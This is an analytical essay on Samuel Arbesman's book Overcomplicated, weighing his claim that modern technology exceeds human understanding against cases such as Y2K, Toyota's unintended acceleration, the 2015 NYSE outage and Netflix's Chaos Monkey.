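# Samuel Arbesman's "Overcomplicated" and technology beyond human understanding

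## What Arbesman claims, and what he means by understanding

*Overcomplicated: Technology at the Limits of Comprehension* is a 2016 book by the American complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman. He argues that many technologies people depend on, from stock exchanges to the software in cars, have become too complicated for anyone to understand fully, including the engineers who build and maintain them. He attributes this to the way systems grow, and he advises people to study technology somewhat as biologists study living things.

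Arbesman has a doctorate in computational biology from Cornell University and a first degree in computer science and biology from Brandeis, according to Hieroglyph's *Sam Arbesman, Complex Systems Scientist* (2014). His earlier book, *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), is about how quickly knowledge in different fields goes out of date. By 2016 he was scientist in residence at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in science and technology start-ups.

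He had published the central idea in January 2014 in *It's complicated*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon. The essay opens with the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to respond. Engineers developed its rules over decades, and Arbesman wrote that perhaps only a handful of living people still understood them. This example is weaker than the thesis, since it implies that a few people do understand the rules. But he added that the system's behaviour sometimes surprises even experts, which is close to the book's claim.

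### The argument

The argument appears in outline in the book's introduction, which Arbesman (2016), in *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, adapted for the news site The Daily Beast. As a list of premises it goes roughly like this:

1. Certain forces keep making technologies more complicated, "no matter what we do". Builders add new parts on top of old ones, link systems together and make provision for rare cases.
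2. Human minds are limited, and the things they handle well are very unlike a large, densely connected system.
3. Some systems have passed the point at which anyone, expert or not, can understand them fully.
4. So people will go on meeting failures that surprise them, such as the computer faults that struck United Airlines, the New York Stock Exchange and The Wall Street Journal's website on 8 July 2015.

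The conclusion in the last line also depends on the assumption that a good share of failures come from the lack of understanding, and not from worn-out parts or careless staff. Arbesman thinks a bug exposes a gap between how people thought a system worked and how it really works, but he does not think the gap always matters. In *Comprehending the Incomprehensible*, a 2016 interview on the podcast Point of Inquiry, he granted that in many cases a team can understand a system partly and muddle through. So the argument implies that some failures of poorly understood systems will be hard to foresee and sometimes hard to explain afterwards, but not that most such systems will fail.

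Arbesman does not call complexity bad, only unknowable and growing, according to *Cozying Up to Complexity* (2017), a column in IEEE Spectrum whose writer had expected a plea for simpler systems and was ready to argue against it. In *Science AMA Series*, where he answered questions from Reddit users, Arbesman (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car, which becomes safer but harder to understand as it learns to cope with more kinds of weather and more odd behaviour by pedestrians.

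Arbesman uses "technology" broadly, to include websites, trading systems, supply chains and even law. In the Aeon essay, he calls the United States Code, the collected federal statutes, a kind of technology and says it has more than 22 million words and more than 80,000 links from one section to another.

The links matter more than the words because they can make a system "complex" and not just "complicated". In the usual sense of the terms, a complicated system has many parts, while in a complex one the parts also act on each other, often in loops. Four components in a row, each feeding the next, are easy to follow, but their behavior can become much harder to predict if the fourth also feeds back into the first. In FIRE's *'The Half-Life of Facts' with Samuel Arbesman*, another podcast interview, Arbesman defines a complex system along these lines, as a large system with a huge number of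 interacting parts. The book also explains the difference, according to the summary service getAbstract, though in interviews Arbesman often uses the two words interchangeably. His argument needs the distinction because specialists can divide a merely complicated system among themselves and each master a share, but this stops working when the parts interact.

### Degrees of understanding

For the third premise, full understanding means knowing a system's parts and their interactions well enough to explain and predict its behaviour, including its failures. Several lesser conditions are easy to mistake for full understanding or for a lack of it.

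A Reddit user asked Arbesman whether he meant only everyday ignorance, such as a driver not knowing what the software in her car does. It seemed odd to the user that anyone could develop a technology that nobody understood. Arbesman replied that he meant technologies that work, at least most of the time, but whose details even some of the people who built them don't understand.

Those people are mostly specialists. An engineer knows one component well and relies on abstraction for the rest. Abstraction hides a component's inner workings behind a simple interface, so that others can use the component without knowing how it works. Arbesman calls this one of the most important ideas in engineering and says that it often works fine, but that in many cases it breaks down. The components turn out not to be separate, and an engineer who thought she needed to know only one subsystem finds that a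 fault depends on something apparently unrelated to her work.

Pooled knowledge is the harder case for Arbesman, because a team could be said to understand the whole if somebody on it understands each part. The host of Point of Inquiry asked him why anything more should matter. Arbesman answered that people who know the separate parts may still not know how the parts interact, and that they often learn of an interaction only when something goes wrong. This seems right, since a team's knowledge is more than its members' separate expertise only if someone, or some document or test, covers the interactions. But some teams do this better than others, and his answer doesn't establish that no team could do it well enough to understand the whole.

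The Aeon essay relies on the most demanding standard, one person's grasp of the entire system. Arbesman describes understanding the whole as "keeping it in your head", and he cites estimates that the Windows source code grew about tenfold in a decade, too much for one person to understand all the parts at once. Many things are beyond understanding by that standard, and it is less clear why that should worry anyone.

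Arbesman does not use so strict a test. When another Reddit user asked how experts manage to improve things they don't understand, he said that understanding is "not really a binary situation". People can understand a system in part, change it, get an unexpected result, learn from that and try again. This is sensible, but it makes the headline claim more modest, because if understanding comes in degrees, "no one fully understands it" is true of almost anything large. On its page for *Overcomplicated*, the publisher, Penguin Random House, adds "not perfectly, anyway" to the statement that Apple's engineers do not understand the iPhone's software.

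In WFAE's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, a column for American public radio, the philosopher Alva Noë took the book to be making an even weaker claim, that no one alive can really understand everything human beings make. That is surely true, but it would be true even if every technology had someone who understood it thoroughly. Arbesman is writing about individual systems. The version of his thesis worth arguing about is that, for some of them, the gaps in everyone's combined understanding are large enough to cause serious failures and to keep investigators from explaining them.

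### Is any of this new?

In his introduction Arbesman retells a story from *The Ingenuity Gap*, by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, about visiting a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977. Backreaction's *The Ingenuity Gap* (2008) quotes the passage, which describes room upon room of "computers, wiring, tubing, and heavy magnets". After an hour or so Homer-Dixon asked his guide, a physicist, whether anybody understood the whole machine. The guide said no one did. Arbesman says the reply made Homer-Dixon uncomfortable and should make everyone uncomfortable. A sceptic can instead find the story reassuring, because people were already running machines that nobody fully understood in 1977, and physics carried on.

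Other critics cite earlier examples. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns, who works in information technology, responded to the 2014 essay that complex computer systems have been too much for one person to understand for decades. He added that people lived in market economies and farming ecologies they did not understand before there were computers. He granted that today's systems are more complex but called this "a matter of degree". The historian Amir Alexander (2016) otherwise agreed with the book in his Wall Street Journal review, *The Rise of the Kluges*, but objected from the history of science. He pointed out that Descartes reached a dead end seeking a physics that left nothing unexplained, while Newton succeeded even though he admitted that he did not know the source of gravity.

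Arbesman answered this when the host of Point of Inquiry raised the thought experiment that no single person knows how to make a pencil. He agreed that division of labour has long put whole manufacturing processes beyond any one person's understanding. But he said that something had changed, perhaps in the past couple of decades, and people can no longer always work out why something went wrong. Whether people can explain a failure is a better test of understanding than whether one person knows the whole process. People can explain why a pencil snapped, even though none of them could make one alone. This test also partly deals with the market economy, because no one designed the economy in detail and so no one had reason to expect an explanation for everything it did.

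Arbesman explains the cause of the change with a phrase from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called computers a "radical novelty". In his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra defined a radical novelty as a break with the past so sharp that experience stops being relevant and analogies mislead. He said that computers contain two of them.

One is depth, the number of levels into which a system is divided. People cope with big things by dividing them into parts and dividing the parts again. A town divides into neighbourhoods, streets, buildings and bricks, with a different profession at each level. A programmer has to use a single technology to go from one bit to a few hundred megabytes, or from a microsecond to half an hour of computing. Both ratios are about a billion to one.

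Computers are also digital. With most older devices, a small change has a small effect. Pressing a little harder on a pencil makes the line a little thicker, and a hammer that suits the smallest and largest nails will suit those in between. In a program, changing one bit can change its whole behavior, so a program that works in two cases may still fail in a case between them.

Arbesman mostly uses the point about scale, comparing an aeroplane's thousands or millions of components with the tens of millions of interconnected lines in a large program. The second point might have been more useful to him, since it explains why knowing part of a program is such an unreliable guide to the rest.

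Neither point shows that a tipping point came in the past couple of decades. Both features belong to digital computers as such, and Dijkstra was describing them in 1988. The accelerator had computers too. Dijkstra does give a good reason to think that software differs in kind from earlier machinery. But the change since computers arrived looks more like steady growth, with one system after another getting too big for the people in charge of it, at different dates. A particular system can reach that stage quite suddenly. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalled in Scientific American's *The Coming Entanglement* (2012) that he once had a whole operating system in his head, which nobody has now. He also recalled that "many years ago" he networked a lot of computers at Berkeley, and one day they all crashed and would not restart because each depended on others.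 Showing a turning point for technology in general would require a record of failures over time in which the share that investigators could not explain went up. Arbesman's introduction, essay and interviews give individual cases instead.

Arbesman also stops short of Dijkstra's conclusion, which was far from resigned. Dijkstra thought that since programs are too large to imagine, programmers should stop trying to and instead derive them by formal reasoning, as a mathematician derives a formula. Dijkstra also warned against analogies between new things and familiar ones, which is hard to reconcile with Arbesman's advice to think about machines like a biologist.

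### Hillis's Age of Entanglement

Arbesman calls the present condition "the Entanglement", a term he takes from Danny Hillis, an American inventor who pioneered parallel computing. Hillis (2010), in *The Dawn of the Entanglement*, writes that a programmer in the twentieth century could have absolute control over a small world with exact rules. Now programming usually means linking systems that other people made, without knowing just how they work. His example is a program that needs the time of day. Programmers once wrote their own clock routine, and understood it. Today the program calls a library routine, which calls the operating system, which uses a protocol for getting the time from other computers on the internet. Few programmers know that protocol in detail, and Hillis thinks it would make little sense for them to learn it. The same dependence on other people's systems is repeated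 across all the airlines, hospitals, power plants and stock traders whose computers exchange information. The result, he says, is something that people created but "did not exactly design".

He was blunter in his conversation with Joy in October 2011. He said the public assumes that somewhere an expert understands it all, and that such experts perhaps still existed in 2000 but no longer do. He told a story about an Australian election in which officials could not tally the votes because a programmer had copied example code that referred to a Sun Microsystems server, and someone in Silicon Valley had turned the server off. The story illustrates well how a fault can spread between systems whose owners have never heard of each other, but it is a poor example of incomprehensibility because somebody did find the cause.

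The fullest statement is Hillis's 2016 essay for the Journal of Design and Science, "The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement", which the Long Now Foundation has republished. He says that in the Enlightenment people learned that nature followed laws, and that understanding those laws let them predict and control it. The computer, a machine made of pure cause and effect, was the high point of this period. It also began the decline, because people used it to build systems whose behaviour they could not fully understand. Institutions contributed to the decline too. A modern corporation or government coordinates tens of thousands of people who have mostly never met, takes in more information than any individual can, and tends to act to survive and increase its resources. Hillis says that in many senses such bodies have goals of their own. People therefore deal with their creations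 as they once dealt with nature, by bargaining and coaxing: "We have built our own jungle, and it has a life of its own." He had already used the jungle comparison at the same 2011 gathering, according to FORA.tv's *World Changing Ideas* (2011). In an October 2016 recording, Web of Stories' *The Entanglement needs a different paradigm*, he preferred the comparison to a farmer, who can grow a crop without knowing how the plants work.

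Arbesman takes the loss of understanding from Hillis's idea of the Entanglement, and not much else. The Aeon essay describes the Entanglement as a trend towards surroundings that are more interconnected and less comprehensible. RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated*, an interview about the book, describes it as a web of systems that are "not just complicated, but sometimes inexplicable altogether". Arbesman treats institutions mainly as bodies of rules, such as the legal code, that have grown unmanageable in the way software does. He leaves aside the merging of the natural and the artificial, which Hillis puts first in the 2016 essay and which includes engineered organisms, artificial limbs and an atmosphere produced by both forests and factories. This omission probably helps the book, because a failed trading system can be explained without settling the large philosophical question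 of whether people are still separate from their tools.

The two men also disagree about how much anyone can do. In 2011 Hillis wanted to build a simpler, perhaps slower, network beside the internet that people understood and could fall back on in an emergency. Joy thought the obstacle was money, because in normal times the market does not pay for security and reliability. In their view, people could still understand the systems that matter most if someone paid for it. Arbesman favours simpler design where possible, but he describes keeping complexity down as a losing battle, so his argument depends heavily on his first premise.

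## How systems grow past understanding: accretion, interconnection and edge cases

Arbesman identifies accretion, interconnection and edge cases as the forces that complicate technology, each making it harder to understand in a different way. Together they can turn a design that someone once understood into a kluge, a cobbled-together solution that works well enough to keep.

### Accretion

A system grows by accretion when people add new parts on top of old ones that nobody removes. Arbesman's favourite example is the US Internal Revenue Service. Taxpayers could file through a website, which he called "a modern door slapped on a dingy old building" in *Why Our Genome and Technology Are Both Riddled With “Crawling Horrors”* (Nautilus, 2015). Behind it were millions of lines of legacy code, the engineers' term for such old software, which programmers had written by hand in the early 1960s.

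Legacy code survives because other things depend on it. An engineer can add a part knowing only where it attaches, but to remove it later she needs to know everything that has come to rely on it, including programs that other departments wrote years afterward. So removal gets harder every year while addition stays fairly easy. Arbesman adds that replacing a whole system is expensive at the start and may fail completely, so people make small changes to the old one instead. NASA flew the last Space Shuttle mission, in 2011, with 25-year-old flight computers that were less powerful than an average smartphone.

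Systems also become harder to understand as the people who wrote them leave. Arbesman told Reddit users that the people who truly understood the tax systems might be long retired or dead. A patient reader can still work out what the code does, but the code seldom records why someone wrote a rule in a certain way, or whether the problem behind it still exists. Deleting the rule is therefore risky, and few people get credit when it goes well.

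### Interconnection and the limits of abstraction

Interconnection links parts and systems, so a change or fault in one can affect others. Engineers limit these effects mainly through abstraction.

The defence fails when components affect each other in ways that the interface doesn't show. Two programs may share memory, a network, a clock or a settings file, and a fault can spread through any of these even if the design shows no link between the programs. In an example from Arbesman's Nautilus article, Google made a routine update to the code that spreads work among its servers. A slight error in the update made the code treat many healthy servers as unavailable, and part of Gmail went down for 18 minutes. An engineer who knew only the mail program would have had no reason to expect this.

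Abstraction also hides a system's workings from its users. Arbesman gives the example of the progress bar, which reassures people that an installation is moving along but does not show which files it is changing. His example appears in an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, which Low (2016) reposted as *Why People Feel Alone in An Age of Entanglement*.

Possible interactions multiply much faster than the parts of a system, as a few calculations (not Arbesman's) illustrate. Ten parts can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A hundred parts can form 4,950, so ten times the parts give 110 times the pairs. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. A program with 30 on/off settings has 2³⁰ possible configurations, a little over a billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

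These are upper limits, because in a sensible design most pairs of parts never affect each other, and abstraction is meant to keep it that way. But a design only specifies which parts should be independent, so someone has to check whether they actually are.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation that a system must still handle correctly, such as a leap day in a calendar program. In the newsletter Computer Things, the software writer Hillel Wayne explains that a programmer can either write a special rule for the case, which makes the program's logic messier, or widen the basic model to include it, which makes the model messier.

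Edge cases that each seem rare enough to ignore can add up to a large number. Suppose a payment system has 1,000 possible exceptions, each independent and each arising once in 100,000 transactions. The chance that a transaction meets none of them is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. So about 1% of transactions meet at least one, and a company that handles a million transactions a day has to deal with about 10,000 exceptional ones.

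Combinations of exceptions are a bigger problem than single ones. Any particular pair coincides only once in ten billion transactions, or once in 27 years for this company. But there are 499,500 pairs, so some pair occurs about 50 times a day. The programmers can test every exception separately, but they will probably not test half a million pairs. Real exceptions also tend to cluster, because a storm or a public holiday causes many at once, which makes coincidences more common.

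The three forces can make a kluge even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a programmer meets a new edge case. The tidy solution would be to change the old core of the system, but its author has left and other programs rely on it, so she adds a special rule in a new layer on top. Then another department connects its system to that layer and starts relying on the rule. The next programmer has two layers that she would rather not touch.

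### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is an example of accretion that began as a sensible way to save space. Programmers in the 1960s often wrote years with two digits because, as Thomas (2017) explained in a lecture on the episode, data was often on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. This causes errors when a program compares dates on either side of 2000. For example, a person born in 65 appears to be minus 65 years old in the year 00. The convention lasted partly for compatibility, but mainly because programmers did not expect their programs to be in use for so long.

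In his Aeon essay, Arbesman concedes that Y2K passed without serious complications. He is startled that the systems were too complex for anyone to be sure of this beforehand. He is right about the uncertainty, but the fault itself was well understood. Nearly all programmers knew that two-digit years would cause difficulties, according to Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017), and most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who thought the alarm overdone, called Y2K "easily described, easily understood, and easily blown out of proportion" in an oral history from Columbia Engineering.

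At the outset, no one had a list of the places where the fault occurred or knew which power plants, telephone systems or chemical plants contained chips that kept track of the date. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at 300 to 600 billion dollars. One software company alone worked on converting more than 3.5 billion lines of code. Nobody can read that much code, let alone understand it as a whole, but the repair only required engineers to find the dates and trace where they went.

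People still disagree about how much the repairs achieved. Umpleby thinks that without them the date change would have seriously disrupted world trade, while Stoll remembers "so much ado about nothing". Some governments and smaller organisations had little to repair, perhaps because they relied less on complicated systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a good example for Arbesman of what can happen when the experts on a system have gone. Its 20 control centres for long-distance air traffic ran on IBM 3083 mainframes from the 1980s. Technicians worried about the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the machines, because date code in it controlled the switch from one cooling pump to another. If the switch failed, a mainframe could overheat and controllers might lose their radar screens. *Air Traffic Control* (1998), a letter from Congress's audit agency, GAO,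 reports that IBM had no confidence in the microcode because it no longer had the skills or tools to assess it. FAA officials were also unsure what CLVM stood for, although it was the name of a part they worried about running out of, with only six spares left.

The FAA hired two retired IBM programmers, as Computerworld's *One more air traffic system tested, 75 to go* reported. With the agency's own staff, they tested the mainframes for about three months and went through the microcode, which ran to over a million lines according to Route Fifty's *FAA* (1998) and about five million according to Computerworld. They found that the mainframes counted years from 1975 in a field that would run out at the end of 2006, so they would fail in 2007 rather than 2000.

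IBM refused to endorse this result, and one industry analyst doubted it enough to rule out flying that week. Later tests also found nothing in the microcode that checked the year, according to *Are We Ready?*, an article in Communications of the ACM. The FAA replaced the mainframes by October 1999 anyway, partly because spare parts were running out, so the result was never tested in ordinary service.

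IBM had lost the knowledge, but it recovered the part that mattered with the help of two retirees and a few months' work. Ten years later, there might have been nobody left to call. The FAA's year 2000 director was less worried about this danger. He said in GCN's *Year 2000 program director has confidence in FAA's success* (1998) that the agency had learned little from the repairs because it already knew its systems "inside and out". That is hard to believe given the auditors' footnote about CLVM.

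### Toyota

Arbesman uses Toyota as an example of an unexplained failure. When the company's cars began accelerating unexpectedly, he writes, "experts could not figure out exactly what had caused the error" (quoted in Hughey 2016, *Arbesman insightful, cautionary*). Alexander writes in his review that outside experts in a lawsuit instead concluded that some of the deaths came from the unpredictable interaction of different pieces of software. He contrasts this with the 1986 Challenger disaster, which investigators traced to a single kind of seal.

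The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronic throttle control, and in early 2011 it announced that they had found no electronic flaw that could cause the dangerous accelerations. NHTSA identified two mechanical defects, accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, and thought that many other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA added that the lack of proof against the electronics did not rule them out as the cause.

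Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software who had examined the source code for longer than NASA, testified for the plaintiffs in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. He told the jury that a small memory corruption could stop a task on the throttle computer, that the throttle could then stay open, and that the car's safeguards would not reliably catch the fault. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified, criticising Toyota's safety process and its use of roughly 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change. The jury found against Toyota, which settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

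NASA had found no software cause, but Barr, who read the code, then described step by step how he thought it would fail. He could not prove this from the wrecked car, because a fault of this kind may leave no trace once the computer restarts. Arbesman is right that some of the crashes lack an agreed explanation, but that is largely because evidence is missing.

When Arbesman mentioned cars with "spaghetti code" to Reddit users, he linked to a case study by Koopman, whose complaint was that Toyota had ignored well-known rules for safety-critical software. Bad engineering can itself make code incomprehensible. Ten thousand global variables, for example, are a severe failure of abstraction and make a program very hard to follow. If Koopman is right, Toyota's code was hard to understand because of choices the company could have made differently, which fits poorly with a theory about forces that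 work "no matter what we do".

### 8 July 2015

Arbesman opens his introduction with the failures at United Airlines, the New York Stock Exchange and The Wall Street Journal. He thinks the likely culprit was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped". Penguin Random House goes further on its page for the book, saying of the exchange's shutdown and Toyota that "the answers still elude us".

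This is wrong about the exchange, which explained the outage within a day or so, as reported in Fortune's *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday* (2015) and Finextra's *Nyse blames bungled software update for outage*. On the evening of 7 July, its staff installed new software on one trading unit to prepare for an industry test of timestamps. The next morning, customers began connecting through gateways, the computers that pass their orders to the trading units, and the gateways were not configured correctly for the new release. Staff updated them before the market opened, but the update caused more communication problems. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found in a 2018 order that connection problems escalated for 47 minutes before the exchange halted trading for about three and a half hours.

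Arbesman can fairly call this a case of interconnection, since the problem was a mismatch between components. But incompatible versions are among the most familiar faults in computing.

United traced its failure to a router that had degraded the network connection for several important applications. The airline grounded its planes for nearly two hours and delayed about 800 flights. The Journal cited "technical difficulties", which is too vague to make its outage good evidence for either side. Officials saw no sign that the three events were related.

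### Failures nobody foresaw and failures nobody can explain

The exchange's staff did not foresee the failure, but they could soon explain it. Arbesman tends to conflate foreseeing a failure with explaining one, as when he predicts more days of "inexplicable glitches". To foresee every failure in the program with 30 settings, its engineers would have to consider a billion configurations, but to explain a failure that has happened they need to examine only one, often with a log of the last change to help.

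Arbesman warns that people should expect unpleasant surprises from systems they rely on, and failures that nobody foresaw are enough to support that warning. He also claims that something has changed in recent decades, because people can no longer work out why things go wrong. The cases offer little support for this second claim, since most of the failures were surprising but later explained. Toyota comes closest to an exception, though even there only the causes of particular crashes remain unexplained.

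The GAO letter offers limited evidence on how often failures go unexplained. The FAA's mainframe system had 29 unscheduled outages in 1997. The agency attributed ten to software and eight to hardware. The other eleven included outages caused by power cuts and weather, and some whose causes remained unknown. Unexplained failures were therefore a minority, though these figures cover only one old system in one year.

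Arbesman's view has some support. Explaining a failure means following one path through a system, and the rest of the system may remain obscure. A month before the router fault, United had stopped its flights because of "automation issues", and LaFrance remarks in the article Low reposted that fixing the cause of one kind of outage does not protect against another. A company could in principle explain every failure it had ever had and still be unable to predict the next one, so it would lack full understanding, which includes prediction. This is a real problem for anyone running an airline, but it is more modest than the incomprehensibility described in the book's publicity.

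### Is it just bad engineering?

Many engineers would say that these systems just needed better engineering. The trade magazine CRN took this view of the July outages in *How NYSE Could Have Avoided Embarrassing Outage*, which linked to an earlier article that blamed poor redundancy and insufficient testing. An engineer who reviewed Arbesman's book for IEEE Spectrum complained that it passes quickly over the usual remedies of abstraction and good coding habits. Marianne Bellotti argues in *Kill It with Fire*, a book on ageing computer systems, that with legacy systems "the problems and the solutions are usually well understood". She thinks the hard part is getting people to provide the time and money, and to keep going.

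Arbesman replies that the forces work against simplicity even when everyone favours it. A tidy new system starts to collect layers, links and exceptions as soon as people use it. In *The collapse of complex software*, Nolan Lawson writes that architects who come in to fix a tangled system add more boxes and arrows to the diagram, partly because an impressive new design helps an engineer get promoted and a plain one can look like idleness. But he adds that a new team often then crosses out the whole diagram and starts again, which shows that complexity doesn't only grow.

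The objection is strongest where companies neglected known practice, as Koopman said Toyota did. It is much weaker against edge cases, because those mostly come from the world rather than the engineers. One of Lawson's readers replied that complex domains produce either complex software or incomplete software. A tax program that left out taxpayers with unusual circumstances would be simpler but incomplete. Interconnection falls in between, because links between systems are useful, but people can choose to have fewer of them or test them better.

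Accretion can persist even when there is money to replace an old system, though it looks like the most curable of the three because somebody could always pay to start afresh. The FAA had an immovable deadline and a replacement programme estimated to cost 607 million dollars through 2008, but it replaced only part of what was old. The auditors had advised that upgrading a safety-critical system one part at a time is simpler and safer. Orr (2000), in *FAA aims to finish tracking system upgrade by 2008*, reports that in April 2000 controllers were tracking planes on new mainframes that ran 30-year-old software. An official of their union compared this to building a bridge with modern steel beams and a roadway of 100-year-old wood.

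## Studying technology as a biologist would

The people who maintain a partly modernized system like the FAA's have to keep it running whether or not they fully understand it. Arbesman's advice to them, and to everyone else who depends on such systems, starts with their attitude toward the technology.

### Fear, reverence and humility

In his introduction, Arbesman says that people tend to react to very complex technology with either fear or reverence. The fear includes worry about killer machines, but also milder distaste, such as when someone rails at an app for its choice of the "best" route. People who revere technology describe it in almost religious terms, and visiting a huge data centre affects them like visiting a cathedral. He thinks both reactions keep people from seeing how messy and imperfect the systems are.

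Arbesman recommends humility. He thinks people should become comfortable with systems they will never completely understand, and keep studying them anyway. The book ends on this theme, according to a review on the blog Books High and Low, though the reviewer did not find it comforting at all. Ten years after the book came out, Arbesman was still recommending humility, along with small experiments, in an interview on the Brain Shaman podcast, *Sam Arbesman* (2026).

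An engineer who fears an old system leaves its faults alone, and one who reveres it stops checking its output. Humility would help her if it led to practical habits, such as writing down her assumptions before she changes a setting and keeping a way to undo the change.

### Physics thinking and biological thinking

Arbesman uses "physics thinking" to mean looking for a few simple, general laws that explain a whole system. On the podcast Rationally Speaking, he gave the example of gravity, where a few equations explain both the orbits of the planets and the tides. He uses "biological thinking" to mean studying a system piece by piece, with attention to its details, history and exceptions.

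Physicists and biologists differ mainly in how much detail they leave out. Physicists joke about modeling a cow as a sphere, and for some questions that model would be accurate enough. Arbesman says that in biology the details may account for most of what a system does, so a model without them may explain little of it.

Arbesman thinks people too readily group technology with physics because engineers designed it. In an excerpt from the book, which Low (2016) reposted as *Overcomplicated Technology and the Need for Biological Thinking*, he explains why it belongs closer to biology. Physical systems often consist of identical parts, such as the particles of a gas, whereas a cell contains a huge variety of proteins and its parts are hard to separate. To see what an amoeba's nucleus does, a biologist generally needs the rest of the amoeba. Large software systems also have a huge variety of parts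 that are hard to separate.

Living things also have a history of tinkering. In Nautilus, Arbesman blames human back pain on a skeleton that first evolved for walking on four legs. He also describes the enormous thorns on the trees in his backyard, which are probably honeylocusts. One theory is that the thorns kept mammoths and giant ground sloths from eating the leaves. Those animals are now extinct, so the thorns are a kind of legacy code. They make sense only to someone who knows what was around when they evolved.

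### Highly optimized tolerance

Arbesman also argues that organisms and technologies both cope well with the shocks they have adapted to and badly with others. People can live in a great range of climates, yet a tiny change in one gene can cause dwarfism, and two copies of that change are fatal. He takes the explanation, called highly optimized tolerance, from the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle.

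Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a model forest. It is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square. If the square is empty nothing burns, but if it holds a tree, the fire takes that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is what remains, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

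yield = share of squares planted − average share of squares burnt

If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees up to a critical density. Beyond that density, most of the trees form one huge cluster that a single spark can destroy, so further planting lowers the yield. Leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks gives a much higher yield. In one version of the model, a program adds trees one at a time, always on the square that gives the best expected yield, and reaches yields above 0.9. The best layouts concentrate the firebreaks where sparks are most likely.

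The same layout makes the forest fragile if sparks start landing in different places. Suppose there are 1,000 trees, half beside a road, where 99% of sparks land, and half in a remote valley, where 1% land. The forester has enough firebreaks to make eleven blocks. She divides the roadside trees into ten blocks of 50 and leaves the 500 valley trees in one. A spark then burns an average of 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 = 54.5 trees, compared with about 91 if the eleven blocks were equal. Then a campsite opens in the valley, and sparks become equally likely in both places. Her plan now loses an average of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 500 = 275 trees per spark, while equal blocks would still lose about 91.

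Small flaws matter too. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, while an extra tree in a random forest makes hardly any difference. A designer can protect against such flaws by accepting a lower yield, as Carlson and Doyle note engineers commonly do.

They stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, but they see the same pattern in computer networks, which can lose a router without much trouble but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that complexity arises mainly to make systems robust and then creates new fragility. This fits edge cases well, because a special rule that protects a program against one rare event also adds a part that can interact with the rest.

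The theory fits accretion less well, since "highly optimized" is an odd description of the tax agency's software or any other kluge. The tree-by-tree program does show that a series of small improvements can produce the whole layout without anyone planning it. But each step in that program has to improve the yield, while many patches to old software are only stopgaps.

### Where the likeness fails

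Arbesman warns in the Nautilus essay that comparisons between biology and technology can mislead, because people who confuse natural selection with engineering design see purposes in nature that are not there. An engineer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and overlook purposes that do exist. Software has purposes, often written down in a specification, so an engineer can compare what a program does with what its makers wanted, which a biologist cannot do with an organism.

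She can also copy a program exactly and run two versions that differ in a single line, whereas a field biologist cannot make an exact copy of a pond. And she can rewrite the program. The honeylocust might lose its thorns over many generations, but a programmer can delete an obsolete feature the same day if she accepts the risk.

These advantages have limits, since specifications leave things out and a copy of a program doesn't include its millions of users. But they still make experiments easier for an engineer than for a biologist, so an engineer can often find the cause of behavior that a naturalist could only describe.

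### Following one bug

In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *The Need for Biological Thinking to Solve Complex Problems*, Arbesman calls for "field biologists" for technology who record its failures and bugs. Suppose a hospital's website sometimes gives two patients the same appointment, and the staff have so far apologised and rebooked. Arbesman would have them start by cataloguing each case, with the time, the clinic and the way each patient booked. After two months they might have 40 cases, 36 of them between 8:00 and 8:10 in the morning.

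An engineer then treats the bug as evidence that the system doesn't work the way the hospital believed. The hospital thought the website checked whether a slot was free before booking it. She finds that check in the code, but it uses a copy of the appointments database, which the hospital keeps to reduce the load on the main one, and the copy can be out of date.

Field biologists study a handful of species at a time rather than a region's whole ecosystem. Similarly, the engineer follows only the path from a patient's click to a confirmed booking and ignores billing and medical records. Where she draws the line matters, because she would have missed the database copy if she had studied only the website. Arbesman calls this choosing the right resolution, but he gives no method for doing it, so she has to rely on experience.

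Next, the biologist disturbs the system on purpose. Arbesman's biological model is mutagenesis, in which researchers expose bacteria to radiation or toxic chemicals to produce mutations, some of which may be useful. His technological example, according to Skyline Knowledge Center's *Why Technologists should think like Biologists*, is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers once an hour while they are serving customers. *The Antifragile Organization*, an article on Netflix's methods in Communications of the ACM, explains that the company resorted to this because engineers could not prove a system of that size correct, and a test suite that captured all its behaviour would be harder to build than the system.

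Netflix runs Chaos Monkey and its other failure-inducing "monkeys" more carefully than the name suggests. Engineers try each new monkey in a test environment and fix whatever goes wrong, until customers would notice nothing. For its first few months on the live system, the monkey affects only services that have opted in. Engineers also stop it during real emergencies so that it does not weaken a system already in trouble. Because Netflix induces only failures that it designed the system to survive, Chaos Monkey mainly tests whether safeguards are where the engineers think they are, and gives less warning of failures they did not foresee.

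Netflix also has a Latency Monkey, which slows messages down instead of shutting servers off. The hospital needs this kind of disturbance. On a test copy of the booking system, the engineer delays updates to the copied database by a minute. Double bookings appear within the hour. When she removes the delay, they almost stop.

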